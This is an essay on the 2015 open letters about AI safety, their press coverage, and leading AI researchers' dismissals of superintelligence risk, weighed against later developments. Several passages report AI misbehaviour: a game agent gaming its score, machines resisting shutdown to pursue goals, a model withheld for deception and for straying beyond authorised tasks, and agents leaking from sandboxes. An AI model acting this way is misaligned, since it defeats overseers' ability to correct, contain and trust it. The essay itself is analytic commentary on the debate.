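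He didn't name the outlets, but examples are easy to find. A picture caption at the science site IFLScience said leading thinkers were urging action "to prevent the creation of terminators". Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor who signed the letter, explained it to general readers in *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* (Walsh, 2015), but even that article opened with a picture of a Terminator mural on a brick wall.

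But only one of Tegmark's eight complaints is about frightening journalism. Six are about arguments for dismissing the danger, such as the claim that machines have no goals, and the last is about people who think humans deserve to be replaced. He answered them in much stronger language than he had used in the letter, and his answers show that reporters were right to suspect its chief organiser was worried about more than mortgages. He wrote that thinking machines might turn out to be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that people might fare like ants whose anthill stands where someone wants to build a dam.

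The institute was not always unhappy with the coverage. In *January 2015 Newsletter*, Galef (2015) told its supporters that media around the world had featured the letter, and listed the BBC and CNET among them without criticism. The institute was a volunteer group less than a year old, and presumably valued coverage from an outlet like the BBC even when the story was inaccurate.

*The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a later page from the Future of Life Institute, says that people who know each other's positions only from press quotations tend to think they disagree more than they do. For example, a sceptic who had read about Bill Gates only in a tabloid might suppose that he expected superintelligence any day now. If this is right, the coverage could have set researchers against the warnings even if it had no effect on the public. The page gives only such examples as evidence, but the mechanism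 is plausible. The private meeting had been designed to avoid this problem by putting the two sides in the same room.

### The weapons letter and two kinds of "killer robot"

In July 2015 a second open letter from the institute drew even more attention to armed robots, this time with good reason, because the signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person making each decision. The Conversation's *Open letter we must stop killer robots before they are built* said the signatories included more than 1,000 leading researchers in AI and robotics, along with Musk, Hawking and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. It then reminded readers that these three had recently warned about the dangers of AI to mankind, and added Wozniak's view, which had nothing to do with a weapons ban, that people would be fine as the robots' pets.

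The letter dominated news coverage of that month's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, raised this in *Don't think of a Killer Robot* (Kambhampati, 2015), his statement for a conference panel called "Who Speaks for AI". He welcomed the attention but thought that researchers were "mostly reacting rather than framing" the debate, which was turning into one about stopping evil AI. He was astonished by how quickly the press had gone from calling AI a disappointment to predicting that it would take over. He blamed some of this on people outside the field and over-the-top reporting, but said researchers were partly complicit, citing the prominence of autonomous weapons in coverage of their own conference.

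Kambhampati wanted researchers to emphasise the benefits of AI, and the organisers of the next year's conference had chosen "Human-Aware AI" as its theme to do this. He also thought that professional societies should help people debate such issues instead of taking positions for their members. His diagnosis is more convincing than his remedy. The coverage of the weapons letter was about a real political demand from people in the field, and a researcher who thinks a weapon should be illegal has a good reason to say so even if newspapers are too eager to cover the subject. Emphasising the benefits would also not have helped readers tell one danger from another.

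By then "killer robots" could mean two different things. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had used the phrase since at least 2012, when Human Rights Watch published a report subtitled *The Case Against Killer Robots*. The weapons they opposed needn't be very intelligent, and can be dangerous even when they work exactly as their owners want. Bostrom worried about a superintelligence with the wrong goals, which a weapons treaty would not address.

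The people involved helped to blur this distinction, though for respectable reasons. The January research document included autonomous weapons among its short-term topics and cited the Human Rights Watch report. The campaign Stop Killer Robots reported the January letter and Musk's gift on its website. The same institute organised both letters, and Musk and Hawking signed both. The Terminator also made the two worries easier to confuse, since the same picture suits both.

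Journalists then went back and forth between the two. In Scientific American, a writer interviewing Tegmark about machines that obey orders too literally moved on to the weapons letter with the words "But there are bigger dangers". The New York Times did the reverse in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), using "killer robots" in the headline for a quarrel about superintelligence.

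Many people worried about autonomous weapons but not superintelligence, or the reverse. Walsh signed the January letter and became one of the best-known campaigners against autonomous weapons, but in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* he called Musk's remarks about AI "alarmist" and said that superintelligence did not need immediate attention. Newspaper readers who had learned to call both things killer robots would have found his position very hard to follow.

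### The press and the famous signatories

The organisers had tried to put the researchers first. The institute's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), opens with the words "Top AI researchers" and doesn't mention Musk or Hawking. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 signatories on the first day and began with Stuart Russell. Hawking and Musk came well down the list, as two of the centre's advisers. Musk told his 1.44 million Twitter followers only that the "world's top artificial intelligence developers" had signed. Latin Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn of Artificial Intelligence Dangers* (2015) quotes this tweet just after stating that Musk and Hawking had "issued" the letter, which they had signed but not written.

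The fame of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk doesn't explain the alarming headlines very well. The BBC and CNET both credited "experts", and Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn* named nobody. Some of the headlines that did use a famous name were tamer. ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* took the word "pitfalls" from the letter, and The Verge's headline, which Techyes' *Elon Musk and scientists agree* reproduces, continued "we need to make sure AI helps humanity". The news agency AFP used neither a celebrity's name nor alarming language in *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015). These few headlines may not be typical, but they show that editors could write an alarming headline without naming a celebrity and could also report the letter soberly.

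The famous names had more effect later in the articles. The BBC, Live Science and ITPro added Hawking's December warning to their accounts of the letter, and Live Science also added Musk's "biggest existential threat". The quotations were genuine, and it was reasonable to tell readers what two prominent signatories thought, but the reporters could have separated those views more clearly from the text that everyone had signed.

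So journalists misreported what the letter asked for and chose the pictures of robots. They would probably have used such pictures no matter who signed, as they did in 2012 when the Cambridge centre first made the news. The talk of human extinction came mostly from Hawking's and Musk's own statements. Without the two men, there would have been less talk of extinction, and quite possibly much less coverage of any kind.

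The organisers' caution may have contributed too. They left the long-term danger out of the letter, so reporters who wanted a sentence about it had to look elsewhere, and Hawking's was the easiest to find. Three weeks later, the director of the Cambridge centre, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that human-level AI was at least decades and possibly centuries away, but that researchers would need that time to prepare. A sentence like that in the letter would have given the BBC something sober to quote, although Selman and the other researchers who thought the subject was getting too much attention might have been less willing to sign.

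## What AI researchers said when they dismissed the warnings

In the winter of 2014–15, AI researchers mostly told reporters that the danger was remote, imaginary or both. They often added that Musk and Hawking did not work in the field, but their better arguments did not depend on that complaint. Most of those arguments combined a forecast that dangerous AI was very far off with an inference that nobody needed to work on the danger yet. Either part could be wrong without the other. AI has since progressed much faster than these researchers expected, but some of them were wrong only about the forecast.

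### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google, and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known comparison. In a February 2015 interview with the news site Fusion, which Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reproduces, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, he said, and the colony might become crowded and polluted, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

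Ng thought the danger was distant because he believed human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs had already been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people. He concluded that human learning must work very differently. He guessed that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, though he said he didn't know, and he worried more about lost jobs.

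His argument has three parts:

1. AI that could threaten humanity is probably centuries away.
2. Nobody can do useful work today on a danger that remote.
3. So researchers should spend their time on something else.

The second part could mean that there is plenty of time, or that people know too little about future machines to prepare for them.

Whether there is plenty of time depends on how long the preparation takes. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), which MIRI published a month before Ng's interview, gives an example. Learning that human-level AI was 200 years away would be little comfort if a safe version was 250 years away, because safety work started today would finish 50 years too late. If the work took only 20 years, researchers could wait 180 years to start it, and Ng would be right.

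MIRI mentioned post-quantum cryptography as a field that had prepared early. Cryptographers were designing codes to resist quantum computers long before anyone had one that could break ordinary codes. If banks and governments need 15 years to replace their codes and a quantum computer that can break them is 10 years away, they are already late. An eavesdropper can also store messages now and decrypt them when that computer arrives, so even a long warning may be too short.

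In Ng's Mars comparison, colonists would notice their planet filling up over decades. Bostrom did not expect that much warning about AI. He told The New Yorker (*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, 2015) that researchers might labour for decades to match a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then "the village idiot", and find that the village idiot was only one small step from something radically superintelligent. Bostrom may have been wrong, but Ng's comparison assumes this without giving a reason.

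The other meaning, that nobody knows how to prepare, is harder to answer. Ng said of evil AI, "I don't know how to productively work on that." Oren Etzioni told The New Yorker that he had explored such questions in a brief paper decades earlier and found the problem too remote to think about productively. Bart Selman told Popular Science that it was a job for "a few people", like the theoretical physicists who calculate the effects of a cosmic cataclysm.

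At a symposium in December 2015, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, defended starting AI safety research early. According to *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015), he thought early research would give the field a framework for later work, although he also called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized". Legg was describing a future benefit, and a sceptic could fairly have asked to see some results first.

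A more concrete answer came within three years. OpenAI trained a program to score as many points as it could in a boat-racing video game, and according to The New York Times it won its points by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. The program followed its instructions, but those instructions didn't quite match what its makers wanted. In 2018 anyone with a suitable computer could study a small case of the third step in Bostrom's argument, even though there was no superintelligence to study. Ng's second premise was therefore too pessimistic, even if he was right that superintelligence was centuries away.

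At the December symposium, Ng said he was glad that other people were studying the ethical side of AI. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the Mars line the following March and added that he didn't mind committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one. He was mostly explaining his own choice of work, and in the original interview he gave reasons for his disagreement along with the joke.

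Ng's joke spread without the reasons behind it, and when it is told with no mention of translation programs or algorithms, it is ridicule. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* describes the comparison as widely repeated among researchers. Ng had a second version about the difficulties of travelling to the star system Alpha Centauri.

Ng's forecast looks poor in late 2026, when AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. No superintelligence exists, so nobody has strictly refuted "hundreds of years". But in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will more likely than not arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. These forecasters have long expected fast progress and may be too early again, but even if they are wrong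 by decades, Ng's forecast would be further off.

### Intelligence and autonomy

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, argued in his December 2014 essay *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy", because people assume that a clever computer will form its own goals and have its own will. He pointed to existing software that had one without the other. A computer virus acts on its own but isn't intelligent, while Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was clever in its way but had "zero autonomy". In a passage quoted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, he compared an AI with its own purposes to a calculator that starts making its own calculations.

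Etzioni argued that AI would be dangerous only if a machine invented its own goals, and that intelligence does not produce such goals, so making machines more intelligent is safe. Bostrom would have accepted the claim about intelligence, which is close to his own orthogonality thesis, but he disagreed that the danger requires a machine that invents its own goals. In his argument, the goal comes from the programmers, and the machine causes harm by pursuing it very well.

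Stuart Russell put this mathematically in a reply that MIRI quotes. If a system chooses values for *n* variables but its score depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the rest to extreme values. Suppose a program divides 100 units of water between farms and a river, and its score counts only the harvest, so *n* is 2 and *k* is 1. If more water always means a bigger harvest, the highest-scoring plan gives the farms all 100 units and the river none, even though the program has no malice and did not choose its own goal.

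Russell's "often" matters because the harm occurs only when something people care about competes for resources with whatever the score counts. If the farms could use only 60 units, the program would have no reason to drain the river. If the fourth step of Bostrom's argument is right, almost everything people care about competes in this way at a large enough scale.

Etzioni was still partly right. A program that only answers questions is safer than one that acts, and a program does not start acting just because it gets cleverer. Somebody has to connect it to the world and let it run. His argument would have been reassuring if companies had kept their cleverest systems as tools, but by late 2026 they were selling agents, which plan and carry out long tasks by themselves.

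In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had no human help, though the institute had switched off their safeguards and nobody was defending the network. These models were both intelligent and autonomous, so Etzioni could no longer have used the virus and Watson as opposites.

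They were also doing what the testers had asked, so the test is weak evidence about whether machines depart from what people want. A Reuters report from September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, bears more directly on that question. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

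Etzioni also gave evidence about timing in his essay, writing that programs in 2014 could not pass science tests for fourth-graders, who are nine or ten years old. Two years later, in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he described a contest his institute had run with a $50,000 prize for software that could handle an eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams worked on it for months, and none scored above 60%, even on multiple-choice questions alone. He put the existential risks "decades away if not centuries away", though he agreed that over a thousand years AI could possibly spell doom.

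Ten years after that interview, Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that its system had correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard medical cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. Only one decade has passed, so Etzioni's "decades" could still turn out to be right, but "centuries" now looks very unlikely.

His school tests were good evidence of what AI could do at the time, but Bostrom had not claimed that it could do more. Brundage complained in 2015 that many opinion pieces listed the limits of present AI and missed Bostrom's point, which was that making future systems safe was a big enough job to justify starting early. MIRI compared this habit to answering worries about climate change by saying that it is snowing outside.

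The limits of AI systems at the time were slight evidence about how soon the danger might come, so researchers were entitled to mention them. But those limits could not show that the danger would never come, or that preparing for it could wait.

Etzioni's essay was reasoned dissent, despite its complaint about "fear mongering", but some of his remarks elsewhere were ridicule. He told people they had a "Frankenstein complex", and in a 2016 article about a survey of AI researchers he quoted an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. In his response to Dafoe and Russell, he said he had apologised to Bostrom for the quotation and that Bostrom had accepted.

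### "Relax. Chill."

Rodney Brooks had more experience of putting robots into people's homes than almost anyone. His former company, iRobot, made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and in 2014 he was running another, Rethink Robotics. On 11 November he wrote, "I say, relax. Chill," in a post that appears on Robohub as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014).

Brooks thought people had mistaken progress in one part of AI for progress towards "sentient volitional intelligence". Most of the recent advances came from deep learning, in which a program learns to recognise patterns from many examples. Such a program could tell whether a picture showed a cat, but it didn't know what a cat was, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and it had no "intent".

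Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need intent, a direct understanding of the world, enough insight into people to outwit them, and hands or tools better than theirs. He considered each of these much harder than landing a winged aircraft on a branch, which engineers had managed only recently, after more than a century of flight. He expected building all this to take centuries. With spectacular luck, he wrote, the next 30 years might bring AI with "the intentionality of a lizard".

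Brooks offered the Roomba as an example of how little robots understood. It doesn't know that people exist, and it doesn't distinguish a person in its path from any other obstacle. He found this reassuring, but it can just as well illustrate the worry. The Roomba is harmless because it is small and weak. A powerful machine that didn't distinguish people from obstacles would be dangerous without any intent to hurt them.

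MIRI had a real example of harm without malice. In 2012, faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital made millions of unwanted trades and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. The software was efficient and had no intent. The example counts only against the claim that harm requires malice, because Bostrom's argument also needs a machine that people cannot stop, and Knight Capital's staff noticed the error and survived it.

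Brooks also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which found that experts did no better than amateurs and that people tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. "To me that says that no one knows, they just guess," he wrote, and in the next paragraph he told everybody to relax. He used the forecasters' bad record only to doubt that human-level AI would come soon. Sotala pointed out in a comment that if nobody knows, it might come soon or might take a very long time.

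Even if he was relying on his knowledge of the unsolved problems rather than on anyone's record, that kind of knowledge was misleading good researchers at the time. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that getting a machine to describe the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least 20 years. One month later, according to The New Yorker, Google announced a program that captioned pictures. Poggio replied that the program was only associating objects with words and did not understand them. "Maybe human intelligence is the same thing, in which case I am wrong," he added.

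Russell liked to tell AI researchers a similar story about physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert's confidence that a breakthrough is remote can be very poor evidence. But it is a single example, chosen to make that point, and it doesn't show that a breakthrough in AI is near, since many that were promised never came.

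Brooks was wrong about how far deep learning would go. The language models that write software and prove theorems in 2026 are deep-learning systems that grew out of work he considered a narrow advance. His lizard comparison is harder to judge. If intent means making a plan and carrying it through many steps, current agents surpassed lizards some time ago, but if it means consciously wanting something, as the word "sentient" suggests, there is no agreed test for it.

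His point about hands has held up better. In November 2026 Robohub reported that AI100, a long-running study based at Stanford, had listed embodied AI (AI with a physical body) among the most inspiring open challenges. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has since argued in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that a dangerous machine might not need hands, because it could act through people whom it manipulates or pays.

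Brooks gave reasons in his post, but he also called the worry "pure fear mongering" and an "immense waste of time", which is contemptuous enough to count as backlash. He also said, without giving an argument, that anyone worried about the Terminator should just close the door, a remark Etzioni quoted in a 2017 lecture.

### Programmers, mathematicians and walls

In January 2015 Selman told Popular Science that the AI mainstream expected computers to reach human level in some abilities, such as speech and vision, within 10 or 20 years, which turned out to be a good forecast. But it was "much less clear" to him that they would ever be great programmers or mathematicians, or do other things that require creativity. He suspected "real computational barriers", perhaps fundamental ones. This doubt challenged Bostrom's first step, because a machine that redesigns itself has to be good at programming.

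Both abilities arrived within twelve years. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A computer can check the proof line by line, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Claude needed only data centres for this work, whereas Bostrom had imagined a machine taking apart the solar system to work on the same conjecture.

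As for programming, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, October 2026). Engineers still direct and review much of the work. But if there is a fundamental barrier to machines programming well, they can get good enough for an AI company to let them write nearly all its software before they reach it.

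Selman's other objection, that adding resources does not bring a proportionate gain in ability, is stronger. Bengio suggested something similar in a January 2015 comment that Brundage quotes. He said AI research might one day hit "a kind of wall" because the difficulty of the problems grows exponentially, and that human intelligence might face the same wall. That could explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. Computers might then become as clever as people, with quicker access to knowledge, but not become the overwhelming intellect Bostrom's book describes. Bengio called this a hypothesis and said that nobody knew enough to do more than guess.

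The hypothesis is still reasonable, although AI has removed one of the best-known examples of a wall. Many computer scientists had assumed that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially with the problem's size. OpenAI's AI refuted this in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. A problem that doesn't take exponential time can still take too long to solve in practice, and AI research is not a logic puzzle, so other walls may exist.

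Evidence on whether AI can speed up its own development is mixed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Inventing something new was much harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to find a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. Selman was wrong about what machines could learn to do, but whether AI will make a sudden leap to superintelligence is still as uncertain as when he doubted it.

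### Facebook's dinner with Musk

Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, had a chance to dispute the warnings with Musk in person. On 19 November 2014, eight days after Brooks's post, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, invited Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto. Two top researchers from the laboratory and two other Facebook executives came too. The Facebook group tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong, but he did not change his mind. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," he told them, according to a 2018 New York Times account based partly on LeCun's recollections.

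A few weeks later Musk called LeCun to ask for the names of good AI researchers for Tesla's self-driving cars. The request was largely consistent with his warnings, because driving software was not what frightened him. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss the dinner in detail, and the newspaper's account doesn't include the researchers' arguments.

According to Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), LeCun, like Etzioni, distinguished intelligence from autonomy, but he also defended Musk a little, calling his comparison of AI with nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". At the December 2015 symposium, LeCun said that machines "won't have the drives that make humans do bad things to each other", and that he could think of no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into them.

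LeCun's argument is a good answer to anyone who expects a machine to want power the way some men do, but it does not answer Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which does not depend on anyone building in such a drive. Russell wrote that a capable system would want to keep running and to gather resources "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". To rebut this, LeCun needed to show either that useful machines would not plan that far ahead or that designers could reliably make them accept being switched off. He may have been right about one of these, but his argument about human drives does not establish either.

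LeCun's forecasts from these years did badly. Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* reports that in early 2015 he considered human-level AI a difficult and perhaps hopeless goal. In January 2016 he said that a machine able to beat a professional at Go was unlikely to exist. Two weeks later DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion five games to none some months before LeCun spoke.

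### What Bengio and Hinton thought, and who has changed his mind

Bengio was as sceptical as LeCun about the timetable. In Knight's (2016) interview with him, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, he said that some people were grossly overestimating progress, that machines improved themselves only "very, very slowly", and that he used to think the field should be called artificial stupidity. When asked whether researchers might accidentally unleash Musk's demon, he replied that nobody had suddenly found "some magical recipe". He had also worried that "crazy people" who believed the warnings might attack researchers. But when Knight asked whether thinking about AI's eventual consequences was still important, he answered, "Absolutely. We ought to be talking about these things." He was more concerned about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about a takeover.

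Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, was hardly dismissive. A New Yorker writer overheard him talking to Bostrom at the Royal Society in London in 2015. Hinton expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070". He placed himself in "the camp that is hopeless" because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, Hinton said "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Asked whether anyone could control such a machine, he replied that less intelligent things did not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones.

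In 2015 Hinton accepted much of Bostrom's argument and disagreed mainly about the timing, while Bengio thought the subject deserved discussion. Neither had to change his views much when progress sped up. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when AI would match broad human abilities, which people had once put decades or even centuries away. Hinton left Google the same year and became "a public authority on A.I. threats", according to The New Yorker's *Are We Doomed* (2024).

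Bengio and Hinton now give such warnings themselves. In November 2026, CBS News ran a story titled *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. The same month, Hinton told an audience in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*. Selman's view had shifted a little by 2018, when he told The New York Times that the systems researchers were creating were very powerful and that "we cannot understand their impact".

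Brooks and Etzioni had not changed their views by March 2018. At a conference in Palm Springs that month, Brooks told the writer Sam Harris that the danger was "something you have made up". Etzioni came up from the audience and spent three minutes attacking Harris's position, which he called "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. Ng was still describing fears of extinction as exaggerated some years after his Mars remark, according to Longterm Wiki's *Andrew Ng Says Threat of AI Causing Human Extinction Is Overblown*. He had also begun to argue that such fears help big AI companies by discouraging competition and open-source software. All of these statements came before the advances of 2026, so they are weak evidence of what the three men think now.

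LeCun's present view is much clearer. He left Facebook's parent company, Meta, and founded AMI Labs, which has raised over a billion dollars to build AI around world models. These systems predict the results of possible actions and use the predictions to plan. Brown University (2026) reports that he called the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS" in a talk there. In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he was not worried about AI causing human extinction. Later that month, he told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction.

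Yann LeCun argued in Seoul that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no all-powerful machine can suddenly appear, and that with proper safety standards AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft. According to a Korean report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he also said that current AI only reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Selman had named those two fields in 2015 as possibly beyond computers, and a machine would need them most to improve itself.

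LeCun had shortened his timetable by 2023, as Bengio testified, but his main objection was that machines would lack dangerous drives unless people put them there. Faster progress does not refute that. Evidence about how capable systems behave could, and by 2026 there was some, though people disagreed about what it showed. After several incidents in which AI agents went rogue, LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers run untrusted software, according to *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026). Better sandboxes would help, but a leak matters only if the software inside does something its developers did not want, which the calculator in Etzioni's comparison would not do.

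## The objection that Musk and Hawking were not AI experts

Critics also objected that the people giving the warnings were not AI experts. Ramez Naam made this objection most plainly in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). He pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, asked what "actual AI researchers" thought, and quoted some who were not worried. One was Michael Littman of Brown University, who called predictions of computers waking up and turning on people "simply not realistic". His department's blog repeated the remark (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*). Earlier that year, Popular Science had also contrasted Musk's "spooky stories" with the calm of "genuine A.I. researchers".

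As an argument, the objection goes like this:

1. The people warning about AI are not AI researchers.
2. AI researchers are not worried.
3. So a reader who knows little about AI should not worry either.

Deferring to experts makes sense on most technical subjects. Someone who wants to know whether a bridge is safe should ask a structural engineer rather than a famous physicist. But this works only if the experts largely agree and their expertise covers the question.

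### Stuart Russell and the other worried researchers

Hawking, Musk, Gates and Bostrom were not AI researchers, but Stuart Russell, who had signed the April 2014 article with Hawking, was. About 1,200 universities used the textbook he had co-written. He had also raised AI risk at a panel of the field's main international conference in 2013, before Bostrom's book came out.

David Krueger, who had joined the field to take part in the deep-learning boom, later recalled that Russell's support should have ended the claim that no serious researcher was worried. Instead, people around Krueger dismissed Russell as "GOFAI", short for "good old-fashioned AI", a nickname for the methods researchers used before machine learning took over. This is one person's recollection, and Krueger shared Russell's worries, but it would explain why Russell's support did so little to quiet the objection.

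The nickname was a poor reason to ignore Russell. His argument was about machines that maximise a score which leaves out something people care about, and this can happen whether a programmer writes the rules by hand or a neural network learns them. The nickname also limits "expert" to people who work on the currently dominant method. By that standard, Geoffrey Hinton would not have been an expert ten years earlier, when deep learning was not yet dominant.

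Other AI researchers shared Russell's concern. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 Slate Star Codex post replying to Naam, Scott Alexander listed ten living researchers, along with Alan Turing and I. J. Good. He included only senior researchers who had made strong statements about extreme risk or the near arrival of superhuman AI. David McAllester, a former MIT professor, had called machines that design better versions of themselves an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training a program by reward), had said that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". Shane Legg of DeepMind had predicted human-level AI for the mid-2020s, which now looks much better than Ng's guess of hundreds of years.

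Not everyone on the list was giving a warning. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected intelligent robots to replace humanity and welcomed them as its heirs. The ten names refute the claim that no real AI researcher was worried, but neither they nor the four people Naam had quoted could show what most of a large field thought.

Alexander thought the two camps were closer than the articles suggested. Yann LeCun, when asked to clarify his position, said that people still needed to think about an AI uprising and "design precautionary measures", even if it was unlikely and distant. Eric Horvitz said that even a small chance justified some effort. Alexander concluded that both sides wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem and nobody to panic. His conclusion fits LeCun and Horvitz well, but not Brooks, who had called the whole worry an immense waste of time.

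### Why Hawking made news and Russell did not

Two days after Alexander's post, *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) recommended it to the Future of Life Institute's readers and criticized the media for focusing "relentlessly" on Musk, Hawking and Gates. For example, Russell knew the most about AI of the four people who wrote the April 2014 article in the Independent, but the headline named only Hawking.

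Editors favored Hawking because readers already knew who he was, and a warning from him was news whatever the subject. A newspaper quoting Russell had to explain who he was and why his warning mattered. Musk's talk of demons was also more quotable than Russell's talk of objectives and values. The coverage therefore gave readers the impression that the worry came from people outside the field, and critics then used this as an argument against it.

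Alexander recalled that in about 2007 people told him to come back when someone other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. Once Gates, Hawking and Musk did, people asked for real experts in the field instead.

### What surveys of researchers found

Only a survey could show whether AI researchers in general were unworried. Müller and Bostrom carried one out in 2012 and 2013, publishing a short version in 2014 and the full paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, in 2016. They asked respondents to suppose that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives the average probabilities for the two bad outcomes.

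| Group | Answered | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 13% | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 13% | 18% |

The overall figures are weak evidence of what AI researchers as a whole thought. Over 40% of the answers came from people at conferences on general intelligence, who had chosen to work on human-level machines and had just attended events that Müller and Bostrom hosted or organised. The answers from the most-cited authors are much better evidence. This group was more hopeful, giving a good outcome a 60% chance, but it also gave existential catastrophe an average chance of 8%, so it is hard to describe its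 members as unworried.

That figure comes from only 29 people, and the 71 who did not answer may have thought differently. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for criticizing AI, refused to take part, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether the non-respondents held different views.

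Oren Etzioni ran a rival poll in 2016 and reported it in MIT Technology Review under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, sent an anonymous questionnaire in March to 193 of its fellows, who are honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. Eighty (41%) answered. The questionnaire quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and had one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

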